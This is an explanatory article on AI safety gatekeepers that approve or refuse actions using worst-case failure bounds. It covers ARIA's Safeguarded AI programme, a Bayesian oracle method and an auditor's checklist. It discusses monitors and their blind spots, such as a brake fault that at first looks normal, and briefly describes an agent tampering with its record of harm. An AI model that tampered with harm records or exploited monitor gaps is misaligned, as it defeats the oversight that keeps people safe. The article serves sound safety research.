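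## Using the bound to approve or refuse an AI system

A worst-case bound can serve as a condition for deployment. Before anyone computes the bound, the people responsible for the system agree on a limit for the probability of failure. They approve a policy only if its upper failure probability is at or below that limit, and otherwise use a default they already know to be safe.

In the repair-or-stop example, with a 2.5% limit, the rule allows stopping but not repairing. Repairing may still be safe, since its failure probability could be as low as about 0.5%. The developers can collect more data on repairs and apply again. If even the lower probability were above the limit, more data of the same kind wouldn't help, and they would have to change the robot.

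The default needs its own proof because switching off is not always safe, for example when a drone is flying over a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an arrangement for self-driving cars in which monitors check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they are about to fail. The backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules, but its proof relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, which correspond to a wider credal set.

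The limit should apply to the main controller and its backup together. Suppose the main controller causes an accident on at most 0.2% of trips and hands over to the backup on at most 5%, and the backup fails after at most 1% of handovers. The probability of failure on a trip is then at most 0.2% + 5% × 1%, or 0.25%. The 1% bound must hold for the states in which handovers happen, which are usually worse than average.

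### ARIA's gatekeeper and its change of course

The UK research agency ARIA planned to build a general version of this rule. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), called it a "gatekeeper" and gave it three AI components. The first would help experts write the world model and the safety specification. The second would search for proofs of probability bounds and output certificates that a formally verified program could check. The third would train the controller to be easier to verify. People would audit the model, and those affected would help set the acceptable risk and decide whether to deploy.

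The thesis called for a single framework that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Its appendix proposed convex sets of subprobability distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Dalrymple argued that probability alone is not enough because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability distribution. A revision of the thesis allowed methods that only approach the right answer as computing time grows. An estimate from such a method can still be too low when the computation stops, so not every gatekeeper would have produced a true worst-case bound.

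ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024), from an early workshop, lists "commutative monads for imprecise probability" as its first discussion topic. A commutative monad is a way of combining uncertain steps so that the order of unrelated steps doesn't matter. Liell-Cock and Staton wanted this property for coin tosses and Knightian choices.

ARIA later funded 22 theory projects, bringing together several kinds of expertise, including imprecise probability. Staton led one at Oxford on the mathematics of combining statistical models, and Kosoy led another, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Alessandro Abate, who had worked on certified policies for uncertain MDPs, led a third on the formal certification of AI agents. In August 2026, ARIA listed Kosoy's project as closed and the other two as active on its *Safeguarded AI* project list.

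By then the programme had changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped an £18 million award for the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations, so he now expected that many of the capabilities the award was meant to develop would arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering such AI than a general chat service.

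Nora Ammann, the new programme director, published the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure.

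Imprecise probability remains one of the toolkit's goals. But many security properties are yes-or-no statements, such as "this program never reads another user's memory", and proving them requires no probabilities. For Ammann, physical systems with a certified controller, monitor and backup remain a later aim. The programme is due to end in 2027, so it may end before anyone fully tests a probability bound as a condition for deployment.

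### Bounding harm with the hypotheses that remain plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gatekeeper that checks each action just before the agent takes it. The gatekeeper starts with a countable list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then computes the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and rejects the action if the highest of these is above a limit C.

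The method ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible. The plausible set includes a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at every step, so the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

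The proof resembles the betting argument for confidence sequences. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it exceeds α. It therefore also exceeds α times any sum of posteriors, because such a sum can't be more than 1.

Suppose there are 100 theories with equal priors of 1%, and δ is 5%. Then α must be below 0.0005, say 0.0004. After some data, the posteriors are:

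| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.095 | 1% |
| C | 0.0049 | 20% |
| The other 97 together | 0.0001 | 100% |

The set contains A, B and C, so the bound is 20%. The average over all the theories is 0.3%. With a limit of 1%, a gatekeeper that uses the average would approve the action, while the cautious gatekeeper, which uses the bound, would refuse it. Raising α to 0.01 would remove theory C and lower the bound to 1%, but it would also require δ to be above 1, which would make the guarantee meaningless.

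This method needs assumptions that a credal set does not. Someone has to supply prior probabilities, and one theory on the list must be exactly right about everything the gatekeeper observes. An interval needs no prior probabilities, and it can leave open how the probability varies from step to step. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as an open problem because they would like to drop the requirement for one complete and correct model. The infra-Bayesian hypotheses described earlier are one candidate for such partial theories.

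However, we can rely on a credal set to contain the true distribution only if we have evidence for its limits. Bengio and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing in advance which probabilities are possible for a given action, because the data rule out theories that predict badly. It also doesn't require the agent to observe the complete state, as an interval MDP normally does.

The method can also guard against tampering with the record of harm. A theory about real harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the same data until someone tampers with the record. If α is small enough, both theories will very probably remain in the set until then. If tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm, the gatekeeper can refuse the first attempt.

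Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent didn't know which of 1,024 theories about the pattern of rewards was true. With α close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a gatekeeper that averages over the theories. A δ of 5% would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

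The experiment also shows why a limit on the risk of each action is not enough. A gatekeeper that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when the limit, C, was 10%. If every action in a run of 25 has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

### What 99% confidence means

The 1 − δ in this guarantee describes the procedure that produces the set, just as a confidence level describes the procedure that produces an interval from data. A 99% level therefore does not mean that a particular set has a 99% chance of containing the true values.

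Suppose a company tests 1,000 robot designs against a limit of one failure in 100 trips. Of these, 20 fail on one trip in 10,000, and the other 980 fail on slightly more than one in 100. Each design has to complete 459 trips without a failure, which is enough for 99% confidence. About 19 of the good designs pass, and so do about ten (1%) of the bad ones. About a third of the approved designs therefore break the limit, even though the test worked as it should.

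The confidence level limits how often a bad design passes. The number of bad designs among those that pass also depends on how many bad ones the company submitted. To turn 99% confidence into a probability that this particular model is right, an auditor would need a prior, such as the share of good designs among earlier submissions. The 99% also covers only sampling error, not the chance that the trips were dependent or that the model lacks an important state.

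A bound on the failure rate means little without its confidence level. After about 4,600 trips without a failure, a developer can report a failure rate below 0.1% with 99% confidence, below 0.05% with 90% confidence, or below 0.3% with 99.9999% confidence. All three statements are correct, but a developer who leaves out the confidence level can halve the reported bound by accepting ten times the chance of error.

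### When the model may be wrong at any step

The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)^n, includes the chance that the model itself is wrong. It holds if the chance of a model error is at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. The guarantee weakens quickly as runs get longer:

| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
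| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the guarantee is only about 37%. A robot that takes one step a second reaches 10,000 steps in under three hours. The robot may be much safer than this, because many model errors do no harm, but the proof does not show that it is. Keeping the guarantee at 99% requires an ε of about one in a million, and confirming an ε that small with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 million error-free steps.

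The guarantee also depends on how errors are spread across runs. If each step has a 0.0001 chance of error on average over all runs, every run of 10,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the guarantee would then be 0, not 37%. If the only risk is a 1% chance that the model was wrong from the start, the guarantee stays at 99% however long the run is.

A monitor can reduce the effective ε. If it catches 99 of every 100 model errors early enough for a safe backup to take over, the effective ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 and the guarantee over 10,000 steps rises to 99%. But monitors are much better at noticing some errors than others. A monitor can react at once if the robot sees something the model treats as impossible, but when a brake responds late to 4% of commands and the model allows at most 1%, the first late response looks normal.

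Widening the credal set makes the model less likely to be wrong, but it raises the failure bound. Suppose a narrow set has a failure bound of 0.5% over 1,000 steps and a per-step model error, ε, of 0.00001. Model error then adds about 1%, so the total risk is at most 1.5%. A wider set might have a failure bound of 1.2% and an ε of 0.000001, for a total of at most 1.3%. The wider set is better here because its total is lower, even though its failure bound is higher. In practice ε is usually a rough judgement, so a developer should report it separately from the proved bound.

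### An auditor's checklist

Ammann expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of finding proofs, which leaves the specifications and assumptions as the parts that people most need to check. An auditor who receives a worst-case bound could ask these questions:

1. **Where did each set come from?** An interval from 10,000 recorded steps and an interval that an engineer guessed look the same inside a model. The developer should give the source of each, and for data, the place, the dates and the conditions.
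2. **What did the developers assume to be independent?** There are several ways to combine two credal sets, and the developer should name the one used. As with the robot's two brakes, wrongly assuming independence can make a double failure look far too unlikely.
3. **Are the confidence level and the failure bound separate?** The report should give both, and state whether the developer fixed the number of trials before testing.
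4. **How does the bound move when the set widens?** The stopping policy passes with an upper failure probability of 2.4%, assuming that at most 10% of robots become degraded. It would fail the 2.5% limit if that share could exceed 10.4%. An auditor who doubts the 10% should not accept the result.
5. **Which choices does nature have?** A bound that fixes the probabilities for the whole run may not hold if they can change from step to step.
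6. **Is it a proved bound or an estimate?** If it is a proved bound, an outsider should be able to check the certificate with a separate program.
7. **Does the proof apply to the system that will run?** Retraining a neural network after verification produces a different policy, and the old proof doesn't cover it.
8. **What happens after a refusal?** The default needs a bound of its own, including for the moment when it takes over.

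If a small change in one probability would reverse the decision, collecting more data on that probability may be more useful than further work on the verifier.

### Sets too wide to be useful

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that the bound won't work for the risks that matter most. Nobody knows how society will react to a powerful AI system. A credal set wide enough to contain the truth about society may allow almost any outcome, and the upper probability of catastrophe would then be close to 1 for every policy. This is the earlier objection about maximin, applied to a regulator's decision.

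Even a fairly narrow set can have this effect over time. Suppose there is good evidence that an AI system managing loans has at most a 1% chance of starting a bank run in any week. The upper probability of a run is then 41% after a year and 99.5% after ten. The true risk may be a thousand times lower, and the bound would still be the same.

A loose bound leads to a refusal, which is not itself a disaster, but people may then use an AI system without a gatekeeper instead. Dalrymple recognised this, writing that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. His plan for international cooperation assumed that safeguarded systems could deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A gatekeeper that refuses nearly everything would not meet that condition.

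Another reply is to choose easier problems. The first ARIA thesis looked for applications, such as balancing an electricity grid, that scientists already understand and that small disturbances don't make unpredictable. This is sensible, but it largely concedes that the objection holds for society as a whole.

The specification can also compare the risk with and without the AI system. Suppose the chance of a blackout next winter is anywhere from 1% to 30%, depending on the weather and on what people do, and an AI controller adds at most 0.1 percentage points in every case. The upper probability of a blackout is then 30.1%, which would fail any sensible limit, even though the controller adds little. The verifier can prove that the increase is small, but only if it assumes the same weather and behaviour with and without the controller. If it bounded the two probabilities separately and subtracted,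 it would get an increase of up to 29.1 points. Dalrymple's proposed specification is stricter than this comparison of total risk, because it counts each person the controller harms who would otherwise have been unharmed, even if the controller protects others. Both versions need a model of what would have happened without the AI system, which is hard to check because nobody observes it.

The most convincing reply is that a wide set can still give an informative bound. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory can cover every possible message, including those from attackers, and still give a failure probability of 0 within the model. The set is as wide as it can be, but the program's design gives every member the same failure probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar limits for hardware, such as AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a certain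 time.

This works when the specification concerns something the designers control. They can prove that a chip will stop working after a year whatever its users do, but not that its users will do no harm before then. When an AI system advises a government or persuades millions of people, the possible harm depends on human decisions that the designers can't fix in advance. Nobody has yet shown how to get a useful bound for such systems, so the sceptics' objection still holds for them.
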